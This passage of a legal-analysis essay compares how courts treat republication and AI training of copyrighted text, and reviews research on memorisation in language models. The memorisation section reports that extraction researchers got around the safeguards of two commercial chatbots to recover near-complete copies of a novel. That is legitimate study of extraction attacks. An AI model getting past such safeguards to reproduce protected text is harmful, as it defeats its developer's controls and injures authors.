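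Advocate General Emiliou, who advised the Court, had proposed a definition in which the artist intends people to recognise the work as an imitation, according to IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026). The Court did not require this. In its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), it describes the exception as covering creations that meet these conditions:

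- they evoke one or more existing works while being noticeably different from them;
- they use some of those works' characteristic elements that copyright protects;
- they use these elements for an artistic or creative dialogue with the earlier works, which others can recognise as a dialogue.

The dialogue may be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. The pastiche need only be recognisable to a person who knows the earlier work, so a court does not have to find that the user intended one. The exception does not cover concealed imitation or plagiarism. The German court still has to apply the test to the song.

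The words "for the purpose of" in a statute therefore need not refer to anyone's state of mind. The Court judged purpose from the finished work, as the American judges did in *Cariou*. But this method depends on an audience that can recognise the borrowing, as a listener can recognise a borrowed rhythm in a song. Nobody can recognise a dialogue with Ruth's post in a file of training data. A generated text might qualify if its readers could see which work it was answering, but that argument contradicts the defence that nobody sees the author's expression.

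### Intent in Cox v. Sony

Three weeks earlier, the US Supreme Court had made intent essential to claims of contributory infringement, which hold one party liable for another's infringement. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music in 2013 and 2014. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, recounts that in those two years Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury found wilful infringement and awarded $1 billion.

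On 25 March 2026 all nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a service provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, for example by advertising the service as a tool for it, or tailored the service to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent but objected to closing off other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting.

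The two forms of proof make this less of an exception to the view that intent is the wrong thing to test than it first appears. Inducement consists of things a company says and does in public, and tailoring depends on what a service can be used for. A provider that privately hoped its customers would pirate music, but did nothing to encourage them and sold ordinary internet access, would apparently escape liability. The Court calls this a test of intent, though judges would mostly apply it by looking at conduct and design.

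Ochoa criticises the ruling for treating services like products. The maker of a video recorder has no contact with its buyers after the sale, whereas Cox served the same customers every month and could learn which of them were infringing. The objection is also relevant to chatbots, because their developers have a continuing relationship with users. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when users generate infringing text. The ruling doesn't settle whether a developer infringes by copying works for training, because a company can be liable for its own copies without proof of intent. The Court also didn't directly address wilfulness, although Cox had asked it to.

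### One scrape with several aims

Even a court that wanted to test intent would often find several intentions behind the same copy. A scraper can collect Ruth's page once, and its operator can use the copy to show the page in search results, preserve the forum for historians and train a model. When Google gave site owners a way to refuse some AI training in 2023, its existing crawlers kept fetching the pages, and an owner's refusal affected only how Google used the copies.

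When a copy is made for several aims, it is hard to say which should count. If one good aim were enough, any developer could pass the test by running a small archive beside its training business. A rule that one bad aim disqualified the copy might force a library to delete a useful collection because a commercial partner also had plans for it. The main aim is no easier to identify, since executives, engineers and archivists may each give a different answer, and some companies copy pages simply because they might be useful later.

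Judging each use separately avoids most of this problem. A court can approve the search index and then consider the training separately, without deciding what anyone mainly wanted at the time of the scrape. The court still has to decide which use the first copy belongs to, and the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* disagreed on roughly that question.

### Aims that change after the copying

A similar problem arises because purposes can change over time. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* traces the practice of training on large, diverse datasets, including many copyrighted works, to university researchers, who discovered that larger datasets produced better models. Companies then built products on the same discovery. A description of the copier's aim may be accurate when the copy is made but out of date by the time most of the training happens.

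Suppose a university laboratory copied the gardening forum in 2019 to study how people with arthritis describe pain. Its researchers did not plan to sell anything. In 2026 they start a company, take the file with them and use it to train a gardening chatbot. If the intention behind the original copy settled the matter, the company would be excused by a purpose unrelated to what it was now doing. If the new aim made the original copying wrong, the researchers would have wronged Ruth in 2019 because of an aim they adopted seven years later.

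Both answers are unattractive, and Scanlon's approach avoids them. Under it, the researchers had to ask in 2019 whether the study justified copying the forum, and in 2026 they have to ask whether the chatbot justifies using the file. Their earlier aim still matters if they told the forum's members about it, because the members may have allowed the copying on that understanding. The new use would then break an assurance, and the researchers' sincerity in 2019 would not excuse that.

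## How courts have compared the purposes of republication and training

American courts mostly try to keep the copier's state of mind out of fair use by comparing the purpose of the original work with that of the copy. This comparison has not consistently separated reposting from training, since courts have excused some instances of each and refused to excuse others. In *ASTM v. UpCodes* (April 2026), a federal appeals court let a company go on posting technical standards word for word. In *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), another appeals court refused to excuse a website that reposted a photograph. A trial judge excused the training in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, but the appeals court that decided *UpCodes* refused to excuse training in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (September 2026).

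| | Copying excused | Copying not excused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republication | *ASTM v. UpCodes*: posting standards that had become law had a different purpose from writing them (preliminary ruling) | *Romanova v. Amilus*: a new message about pet photography did not justify showing the photograph |
| Training | *Bartz v. Anthropic*: training a language model on books was highly transformative | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*: training a legal search engine on headnotes had much the same purpose as the headnotes |

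*UpCodes* and *Ross* are the most useful pair of cases to compare. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided them less than six months apart. UpCodes showed readers every word it copied and is winning so far, while ROSS lost even though it showed its users none of the headnotes.

### Standards that became law

ASTM, the American Society for Testing and Materials, is a non-profit organisation that writes technical standards for many industries and pays for the work by selling and licensing them. Legislatures often make a standard binding by naming it in a law without reprinting it, so a builder who reads the law learns which standard applies but not what it requires.

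UpCodes is a start-up with a searchable database of building codes and standards. In 2024 it began posting ASTM's standards, including ten that the 2018 International Building Code had adopted. Several places, including Philadelphia, have made that code law. Anyone with a free account can read the standards on UpCodes, and subscribers pay for extras such as bookmarks, annotations and AI tools. ASTM sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have made UpCodes take the standards down during the case. The trial court refused, and on 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the refusal.

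According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the appeals court accepted that UpCodes's copies of ASTM's standards were unaltered but found their purpose transformative. ASTM writes the standards to improve health and safety by spreading good practice in an industry, while UpCodes posts them so that people can read the laws they have to obey. The court also thought UpCodes had an especially strong justification for copying, because nobody can publish the law without copying it. That justified copying whole standards, since a builder may have to read all of one to comply, and even the parts that impose no duty can help explain the parts that do.

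The court was much less sure about market harm. It accepted that the free copies were effective substitutes for ASTM's own. But ASTM had since updated nine of the ten standards, while UpCodes still displayed the older versions. The judges could not tell whether free access to an old version reduced sales of the new one. They also didn't know how much of ASTM's revenue came from standards that had become law. They called this factor "equivocal" and found that the other three favoured UpCodes.

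ASTM objects that the copying has cost it revenue. The court conceded that a serious loss might discourage ASTM from updating its standards, which would harm the public that the free copies are supposed to help. The judges would have given that concern more weight if they had known the size of the loss. An engineer who needs the 2018 text has little reason to buy it once UpCodes gives it away, so ASTM has at least a plausible complaint on the view that copying is wrong when it replaces the author. The view that copying is harmless when nobody reads the copy doesn't help UpCodes, because people do read its copies. UpCodes succeeded because governments had turned ASTM's standards into law.

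### The photograph of a woman with snakes

Jana Romanova took a photograph of a woman with her pet snakes and licensed it to National Geographic. Amilus, which sells subscriptions to its website, published the picture without a licence. Amilus never responded to Romanova's lawsuit, but the trial judge raised fair use on its behalf and dismissed the case. The judge said Romanova wanted to show people at home with snakes they had bonded with, while Amilus wanted to tell readers how much pet photography was circulating online.

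The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reversed that decision in May 2025. Judge Pierre Leval wrote the opinion. He had also written the Google Books ruling, and his 1990 article *Toward a Fair Use Standard* had introduced the idea of transformative use. Leval reasoned that a different message was not enough to make the copying fair, because a copier also needs a justification for taking the work. Criticizing the original can justify copying it, and so can giving people useful information about it, as a search tool does. Amilus did neither, and showed its readers Romanova's picture for much the same reason that magazines pay to show such pictures.

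If the trial judge had been right, a website could repost almost anything by presenting it as an example of a trend. The owner of the other gardening site, for example, could repost Ruth Hallam's 700 words under the headline "More gardeners are writing about their health" and claim a different purpose from hers.

UpCodes and Amilus both reposted complete works, and both could describe a purpose that differed from the author's. But UpCodes needed ASTM's exact words because they were the law, while Amilus could have made its point by licensing any pet photograph.

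### From headnotes to a search engine

ROSS built a search engine to answer legal questions in ordinary language. It drew on about ten million judicial opinions, which have no copyright, and returned the passages most relevant to a user's question. Every sentence it displayed came from an existing opinion, because it was not generative AI.

To teach its program what makes a passage relevant, ROSS bought roughly 25,000 memos from a contractor, LegalEase. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the drafters had labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The drafters used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes to frame their questions. According to Montgomery-Reeves, the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS therefore benefited from the wording of Westlaw's editors and often from their judgement about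 which passage supported the point. Engineers converted the memos into machine-readable form, and the program searched for patterns connecting questions with good answers.

Judge Stephanos Bibas of the Third Circuit, sitting as the trial judge in this case, compared 2,830 memo questions one by one with the headnotes and the underlying opinions. He found that 2,243 headnotes had been so plainly copied that no reasonable jury could disagree. The real questions are under seal, so he invented an example in which a headnote defines originality as independent creation with "some minimal degree of creativity" and the memo asks whether originality means that.

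In 2023, Bibas left fair use to a jury because he thought ROSS might have created "a brand-new research platform that serves a different purpose than Westlaw". He studied the case more closely before the trial and changed his mind, and in February 2025 he rejected the defence himself, although what ROSS had done was the same. He looked to the "broad purpose and character" of the use and concluded that ROSS had taken the headnotes to make a competing research tool easier to build. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025) summarises the purpose he attributed to both companies as "facilitating legal research".

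Bibas acknowledged that the hidden training step made the comparison "much trickier". Earlier courts had allowed copying at an intermediate stage, most famously in *Sega v. Accolade*. Bibas did not follow those cases because they concerned computer code, which is more functional than most writing, and because the copiers had to copy the code to reach the unprotected ideas inside it, whereas ROSS could have written its own questions or paid LegalEase to write them without Westlaw's help.

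Bibas gave ROSS credit for keeping the headnotes from its users. Under the third fair use factor, the amount taken, he asked how much text ROSS had made available to people who might read it in place of the original. ROSS had made none available, so it won that factor. It also won the second factor, because headnotes are less creative than novels or paintings. But Bibas gave more weight to purpose and market harm, and ROSS lost on both. The absence of readers, which settles the question on one moral view, had only a minor role in his ruling.

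### The Ross appeal

On appeal, ROSS and Thomson Reuters described the same training differently. ROSS asked whether fair use protected its "internal use" of headnotes as training data for a tool "that produced only non-infringing outputs", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case page, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Weintraub's *AI Training and Copyright Infringement* describes a narrower version of ROSS's defence, in which the program analysed the headnotes only to find language patterns. ROSS called the use "spectacularly transformative" in its opening brief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). Thomson Reuters answered, in Stevens & Lee's summary, that a competitor had copied its editors' work to build a substitute.

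At the hearing in June 2026, the judges repeatedly asked ROSS's lawyer how its product differed from Westlaw, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Asks How Legal Tech AI Tool Differed From Westlaw*. That question favoured Thomson Reuters because it compared the finished products. If the judges had asked how a training file differed from a headnote, ROSS could have answered easily.

Montgomery-Reeves conceded in the September opinion that training "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But ROSS had trained the program for its research platform, and the court called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). There was also evidence that ROSS competed with Westlaw. Its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, it advertised prices "in line with" Westlaw's, and some law firms found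 it a usable enough replacement to switch.

The court also counted harm to the market for licensing headnotes as AI training text, which it called "rapidly developing" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). The lack of licences to outsiders did not prove that no such market existed, and Thomson Reuters was already training its own search products on the headnotes. Mills presents this as a general rule that training is unfair wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, which goes too far because the court had also found direct competition and a highly similar purpose. But the court's reasoning does conflict with *Kadrey v. Meta*, which rejected the argument about lost training fees as circular, and it helps large owners most, since a company that trains its own AI on its own archive can cite that as evidence of a market.

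### How generally to describe a purpose

ROSS's purpose differed from Westlaw's if its purpose was to predict which passage answers a question. It was the same as Westlaw's if its purpose was to help lawyers find the law. Both descriptions are true. Lawyers can describe the copying in the other three cases in two ways as well:

| Case | A description that separates the purposes | A description that joins them |
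| --- | --- | --- |
| *UpCodes* | ASTM recommends good practice, and UpCodes publishes the law | Both tell builders what a standard requires |
| *Romanova* | Romanova portrayed a woman and her snakes, and Amilus reported a trend | Both showed readers an interesting picture of a person with pets |
| *Bartz* | The authors wrote books for people to read, and Anthropic modelled language | Both supplied readers with good writing |
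| *Ross* | Westlaw's editors summarised points of law, and ROSS taught a program to match passages to questions | Both helped lawyers find the law |

The Third Circuit described UpCodes in terms from the middle column and ROSS in terms from the right-hand column. If it had swapped the columns, UpCodes would have looked like a rival publisher that gave away ASTM's product to attract subscribers, and ROSS like an engineering project that used headnotes as examples. Twenty days after deciding *UpCodes*, the court ordered both sides in the ROSS appeal to explain, in no more than seven pages, what effect the new ruling had, according to a docket entry in the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026).

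Describing a copier's purpose by the immediate technical step would reward the copier for its method. Training would almost always count as having a new purpose, because hardly anybody writes in order to adjust a model's weights. A company could copy a rival's entire product into a training file, use the model to replace the rival, and still describe its purpose as finding patterns.

A court could instead describe the purposes at the level at which customers compare the products. Law firms chose between Westlaw and ROSS, so "legal research" seems about right. This approach fits the view that copying is wrong when it replaces the author, and it gives judges something to check besides their own sense of what is similar. But it makes the first fair use factor largely repeat the fourth, which already covers market harm. It also doesn't explain *UpCodes*, where the court accepted that the copies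 could replace the originals and still called the purposes distinct.

It works better to ask why the copier needed this particular work. UpCodes couldn't publish the law without ASTM's words. Amilus could have used another photograph, and ROSS could have written its own questions. *Bartz* is harder to classify, because Anthropic probably didn't need any one author's book but may have needed a great many books. The developer may therefore have a very good reason to copy without permission if the court considers the whole collection, but never has a good one if the court considers each book separately. This is another form of the problem of how generally to describe the use.

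Need is also a different kind of reason from the ones behind the moral views. When UpCodes shows that it had to copy ASTM's standards, it gives a reason to accept ASTM's loss, but it doesn't show that ASTM lost nothing. In Ruth's case, a chatbot's developer could hardly claim to need her 700 words. It could claim to need large amounts of ordinary English, but that wouldn't answer her complaint that nobody asked her.

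### Critics and limits of the pair

Binding law is an unusual subject for copyright because people have to obey it whether or not they can afford a copy. The court in *UpCodes* thought that adoption into law had moved the standards even further from what copyright mainly protects. Ruth's advice about raised beds isn't binding, so the ruling gives little support to a site that reposts it. The case is also at an early stage. The Third Circuit decided that UpCodes was likely to succeed, but it had limited evidence about revenue, whereas it decided *Ross* on undisputed evidence of competition. If ASTM provides better figures, the market factor could still weigh against UpCodes.

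Critics of *Ross* say that it gives a private company too much control over statements of law. EFF, the civil liberties group, called Bibas's second ruling "particularly worrisome" because a headnote is only a few lines that copy or summarise one conclusion from a judge's opinion. EFF also says that he had first ruled ROSS's use fair, but he had only left the issue to a jury. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the appeals court did fair use "a disservice" and got merger wrong, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect a sentence if there are hardly any other ways to express the same idea. Bibas had rejected the merger defence because he thought people could state a point of law in many ways.

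These critics have a point when a headnote closely follows a judge's own sentence, as Westlaw's editors generally try to ensure, because there may be few other accurate ways to say the same thing. But the ruling on the 2,243 headnotes covered only those whose wording was close to the memo question and not to the opinion. The same court let UpCodes copy whole standards and stopped ROSS from using short summaries. These outcomes can be reconciled because the public needs ASTM's text to read an adopted standard but can read judicial opinions without Westlaw's summaries.

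ROSS has asked all the Third Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The company went out of business long ago.

Commentators also disagree about how far the ruling reaches. After Bibas's decision, Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called ROSS's technology "a decidedly niche application". Bibas had noted that only non-generative AI was before him, and the appeals court made a similar point. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nevertheless expect the appeals court's reasoning to come up in other AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues that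 the ruling should concern companies defending generative AI.

The difference between ROSS's tool and a chatbot could help either copyright owners or chatbot developers. ROSS's tool displayed only judicial opinions, so it could not have shown a user a headnote, and ROSS still lost. A chatbot can reproduce its training text, so its developer might seem to have a weaker case. But ROSS's tool had only one use, which was the same as Westlaw's. A chatbot has many uses, so it is harder to say that it has the same purpose as any one book or post it was trained on.

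### A school website and a photograph of Córdoba

The European Union has no general fair use defence, so its courts can decide a reposting case without comparing purposes in this way. In *Land Nordrhein-Westfalen v. Renckhoff* (2018), a pupil at a German school found a photograph of the Spanish city of Córdoba on a travel website, where nothing prevented people from downloading it. She used it in a presentation for a language class and named the website as her source, and the school posted the presentation online. The photographer, Dirk Renckhoff, said he had given permission only to the travel site.

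The EU Court of Justice held that the school had communicated the photograph to a "new public", because Renckhoff had agreed to show it to the travel site's visitors and the school showed it to other people. The Court distinguished a copy from a link because links to the photograph would stop working if Renckhoff removed it from the travel site, but the school's copy would stay up. The school's educational aim did not change this. EU countries may allow some copying for teaching, but the school would need one of those exceptions to cover its use.

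The Court's adviser, Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, had recommended the opposite result, partly because anybody on the internet could already see the photograph. That is a fair objection to the phrase "new public", since visitors to the school's website could also have found the picture on the travel site. The Court's point about control is stronger. It doesn't depend on how anyone describes the school's purpose, and Ruth loses the same control when she deletes her post and the other gardening site keeps it up.

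*Renckhoff* comes closer than the American rulings to capturing two moral complaints about reposting, that the author loses a say over the audience and that the copier exceeds the terms on which the author shared the work. But its test concerns audiences, so it barely applies to training. A developer that shows Ruth's post to nobody does not communicate it to any public. EU law covers the developer's copies through a separate right of reproduction, which applies even if Ruth's audience never changes.

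### Books that Meta may have uploaded

A company may also republish books in the same download that collects them for training. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* claim that Meta distributed their books to other people this way. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that splits a file into pieces. A computer that is downloading a file receives pieces from other users and, by default, sends them the pieces it already has. Meta says it took steps to prevent seeding, which is sharing a file after downloading all of it, but the plaintiffs argue that its computers also uploaded pieces during the downloads.

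Judge Chhabria excused the copying for training but left for later the authors' claim that Meta sent parts of their books to strangers, who could combine them with pieces from other users and read the result. If the claim is true, what Meta did was much closer to reposting than to training, even though it apparently had no wish to give anyone free books.

Meta uploaded pirated books while file-sharing to get training data, so its aim doesn't distinguish the uploads from the training. A court could describe the uploads as a step in acquiring that data and excuse them along with the training, or describe them as giving pirated books to the public, which would be very hard to excuse. Anyone who thinks training is harmless because nobody reads the copies should prefer the second description, because people can read the uploaded copies. Anyone concerned with replacement would ask whether the uploads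 added much to the supply of pirated books. They may have added very little if thousands of other users were already sharing the same files.

### The pending motions in the OpenAI case

Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the newspapers' and authors' claims against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, now faces the same choice of description. Motions for summary judgment, which would let him decide the fair use defence without a trial, were still pending in late October 2026.

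Stein doesn't have to follow *Ross*, because his court is in the Second Circuit, but he does have to follow that circuit's precedents. These include *Google Books*, which excused a search tool that gave people information about books, and *Romanova*, which requires a justification for copying even when the copier has something new to say. OpenAI's purpose looks new if it copied articles to learn statistical patterns in language, as the Justice Department argues, but looks a good deal like a newspaper's if it copied them to answer questions that people used to take to a newspaper.

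The Third Circuit could compare ROSS with Westlaw because each product had one main use. The same training serves ChatGPT users who ask about yesterday's election and those who want help with a spreadsheet, so if Stein compares ChatGPT with a newspaper, he will have to decide how much weight to give each use.

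## Whether a trained model republishes its training text

Courts that compare purposes usually treat training and republication as separate acts, but the two overlap if a model retains an author's text and later outputs it to a user. The argument that training is harmless because nobody reads the copies therefore depends partly on how much training text models reproduce, which researchers can measure.

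### How researchers measure memorisation

A model has memorised a passage when it retains the text closely enough to reproduce it. Nobody can search a model's weights for such a passage, so researchers try to extract it. They usually give the model 50 tokens from a text in its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50 tokens, about 37 words.

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it may reproduce a passage on one attempt and not on the next. Researchers can calculate the chance that it reproduces the passage by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each correct token. If each correct token has the same probability p, the chance of reproducing an n-token passage is pⁿ.

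| Probability of each token | Chance of 50 tokens in a row | Chance of 900 tokens, the length of Ruth Hallam's post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.999 | 95.1% | 40.6% |

If the model gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, it would reproduce them all about once in 194 attempts. That is still far too often to be luck, because a paragraph can continue in so many other ways. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, using a novel published after the models they tested had finished training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage from the novel had even a 10⁻¹³ per cent chance of appearing in a model's output.

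Short matches are much weaker evidence of memorization than long ones. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) cites a test in which the open model OLMo 2 reproduced ten-token continuations from texts outside its training data about a quarter as often as continuations from its training data. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.02 per cent for text outside the training data and 0.74 per cent for training text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that people who cite this research in lawsuits sometimes overstate what their evidence can support.

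### Two hundred books in open models

In a study revised in July 2026, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. They picked half of the books at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and some by the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

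They began a new test every ten characters, which meant about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. A passage counted as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly. The researchers then calculated how much of each book these passages covered.

Most models had memorised hardly anything from most of the books. The main exceptions came from Meta's larger Llama models, and even those varied enormously from book to book:

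| Book | Share extractable from Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | About 96% |
| *The Alchemist* | About 49% |
| *Beloved* | About 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Under 0.4% |

The researchers extracted only 4 to 6 per cent of *The Alchemist* from models of similar size made by two other developers. Starting from the first few words of *Harry Potter*, they got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

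An average hides how much memorisation varies between books. For passages drawn at random from Books3, Llama's extraction rate was only about 0.6 per cent. Defendants cite such figures to call memorisation a rare fault. The average is accurate, but it is little comfort to an author whose entire novel is in the model. It is equally misleading for a plaintiff to cite *Harry Potter* as evidence that the model contains every book. Llama memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the first named plaintiff in the case against Meta. Prompted with longer opening passages, the same model produced most of a book by another plaintiff, Ta-Nehisi Coates.

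These figures are lower bounds. When the researchers gave Llama 800 tokens of *Beloved* at a time instead of 50, the extractable share rose to nearly 80 per cent. But nobody would read a novel that way, because they would need to have most of the text already.

### What deployed models show to users

Companies add safeguards to the models they sell, so results for open models may not apply to them. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They recovered about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. For Claude and GPT-4.1 they had to get around the safeguards first. They used different settings for each system and reported the most successful, so the figures can't be used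 to rank the companies. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less, and all four models are now old.

Few people ask a model to reproduce a novel word for word. Barmina and colleagues tested what models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract anything. They used three open models with public training data, so they could check every output against all of that data. Given an everyday sentence to continue, the models reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of training data in 0.4 to 0.9 per cent of cases. The rate rose to between 1.4 and 2.8 per cent for sentences closer in subject to the training data, and to between 9 and 13.6 per cent for the openings of training documents.

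With no prompt, one model produced such a run 41 per cent of the time. Most of the longest runs were software licences, code and templates, which few people would mind seeing repeated. The researchers tested models that had not yet been trained to act as chatbots, and warn that chatbots could copy more or less than these models did. Still, ordinary prompts seem to produce much less copied text than deliberate extraction does.

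Even a low rate of reproduction can produce many copies, because millions of people use the same model. If a million people each gave a model the opening of a passage that it had a 0.1 per cent chance of completing, about a thousand would receive the rest. For most passages, though, hardly anybody would ever type the opening.

### Why reposting makes a text easier to memorise

Training on a passage once makes a model only slightly more likely to produce it, and later training on other text can undo the effect. If the passage appears repeatedly in the training data, the small increases add up.

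In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested memorisation by inserting texts into training data a known number of times, from zero to 256. One of their larger models could not measurably reproduce Wikipedia passages word for word after four copies, but began to after 16. Even at four copies, though, it assigned the passages a higher probability than it otherwise would have. Whether it had "memorised" them therefore depended on the measure, and Wei and colleagues doubt that any single number will be much use in copyright disputes.

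In the Hubble models, the same number of copies also left a weaker trace when the body of training text was larger, and passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training were forgotten by the end. But larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a passage. The threshold of 16 copies therefore doesn't apply to commercial systems, which are larger than the Hubble models and train on far more text. These two differences affect memorisation in opposite ways.

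Developers can remove duplicates before training. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that models trained without this step generated about ten times as much memorised text. Copies that differ slightly are harder to catch, and *Merlin* (2026) cites an estimate that they add about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies do.

Suppose 15 gardening sites repost Ruth's piece, each with its own headline and a few cuts. A program that removes only identical pages would keep them all, and on that estimate they would contribute about as much as 12 exact copies. Each site has shown Ruth's piece to readers she didn't choose, and together they have made it more likely that a model will someday reproduce her words for more such readers. The sites didn't intend this, and the developer didn't intend to favour her post, so examining either party's aims would not reveal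 the combined effect.

Developers can also limit memorisation by changing how they train a model. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model trained with Goldfish Loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training objective so that the model never learns a long passage as one unbroken sequence. To test this, the developers planted passages from public-domain books in the training data, and the model's word-for-word recall of them stayed at the baseline. Memorisation therefore depends partly on the developer's choices, which weakens the excuse that it is an unavoidable accident.

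### A post that appears once

Most of what people post online is closer to Ruth's 700 words than to *Harry Potter*, because it isn't widely quoted at length elsewhere. The survey found that models seldom memorise rarely duplicated text, so if her piece appeared once in trillions of tokens, a model would probably never reproduce it.

A model can reproduce text that appears only once in its training data. Barmina and colleagues found that one model produced such runs of text in 6.6 per cent of outputs made without a prompt, though some of these runs may closely resemble other text, such as a standard licence with one name changed.

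Ruth could test an open model by calculating the probability it assigns to her sentences. With a commercial chatbot she could only ask questions and look at the answers, and failing to find her post wouldn't prove that it was absent. She also can't know how many copies of it the developer used.

The evidence supports the no-reader view quite well for someone like Ruth, and much less well for J.K. Rowling. This distributes protection oddly, since famous authors have the strongest complaint that a model republishes their work and can also best afford to sue. Ruth's other complaints, that the developer drew readers away or broke the terms on which she posted, don't become weaker because a model doesn't retain her sentences.

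A class action would also be difficult. Cooper and colleagues point out that it requires claimants with common issues, but the extent of memorisation differs between models and even between books by the same author, so each claimant might need a separate test.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

The Munich Regional Court has treated text memorised by a model as a copy even before anyone asks the model for it. GEMA, which collects licence fees for composers, lyricists and publishers, had sued OpenAI over nine German songs, and the court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025.

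Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the models returned the lyrics in response to simple questions that named the song. The court thought the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. OpenAI argued that its models had learned from the training data without storing it, and that users were responsible for whatever text they requested. The judges rejected both arguments. RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* quotes their finding that "both the memorisation in the language models and the reproduction" infringed copyright.

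OpenAI had also objected that GEMA could not identify which data in the model were the lyrics. The court didn't require this, because it considered the lyrics fixed in the weights if someone could retrieve them. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court noted the models gave the tokens of the memorised lyrics very high probabilities, often close to 100 per cent. As the table of probabilities shows, a model reproduces a long text intact only if nearly every token has a probability that high.

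The court also refused to apply the EU's exception for text and data mining, because a lasting copy in the model doesn't help analyse the text. The ruling therefore doesn't forbid all training. According to the law firm MME (2026), the decisive point was that the models could return whole lyrics almost word for word. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the decision covered only "a limited set of lyrics".

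OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the same court ruled largely for GEMA in its case against Suno. That ruling isn't final either. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno may not copy six well-known songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", or train on them without permission.

The EU Court of Justice may settle some of these questions. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges declined to refer their case to that court but mentioned a Hungarian case already pending there. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has since suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing responses.

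### Getty v. Stability AI

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from descriptions. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that any training had happened in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about the model's outputs.

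Getty's remaining copyright argument was that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the United Kingdom by making the model available there. Under British law, an imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this covered a model made by copying its photographs, even if the model no longer contained them. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as software, but held that an infringing copy must contain a copy or have contained one. Training on Getty's photographs had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but the weights had never stored the photographs.

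The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* contrasts this result with the one in Munich. The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the Munich judges had evidence that specific lyrics came out of the model almost intact, while Smith decided the case on the basis that the pictures were not in the model. A British court that saw evidence like GEMA's might well find that a model contained a copy. The deeper difference is that Smith asked whether the model stored the works, while the Munich judges inferred storage from what the model could produce.

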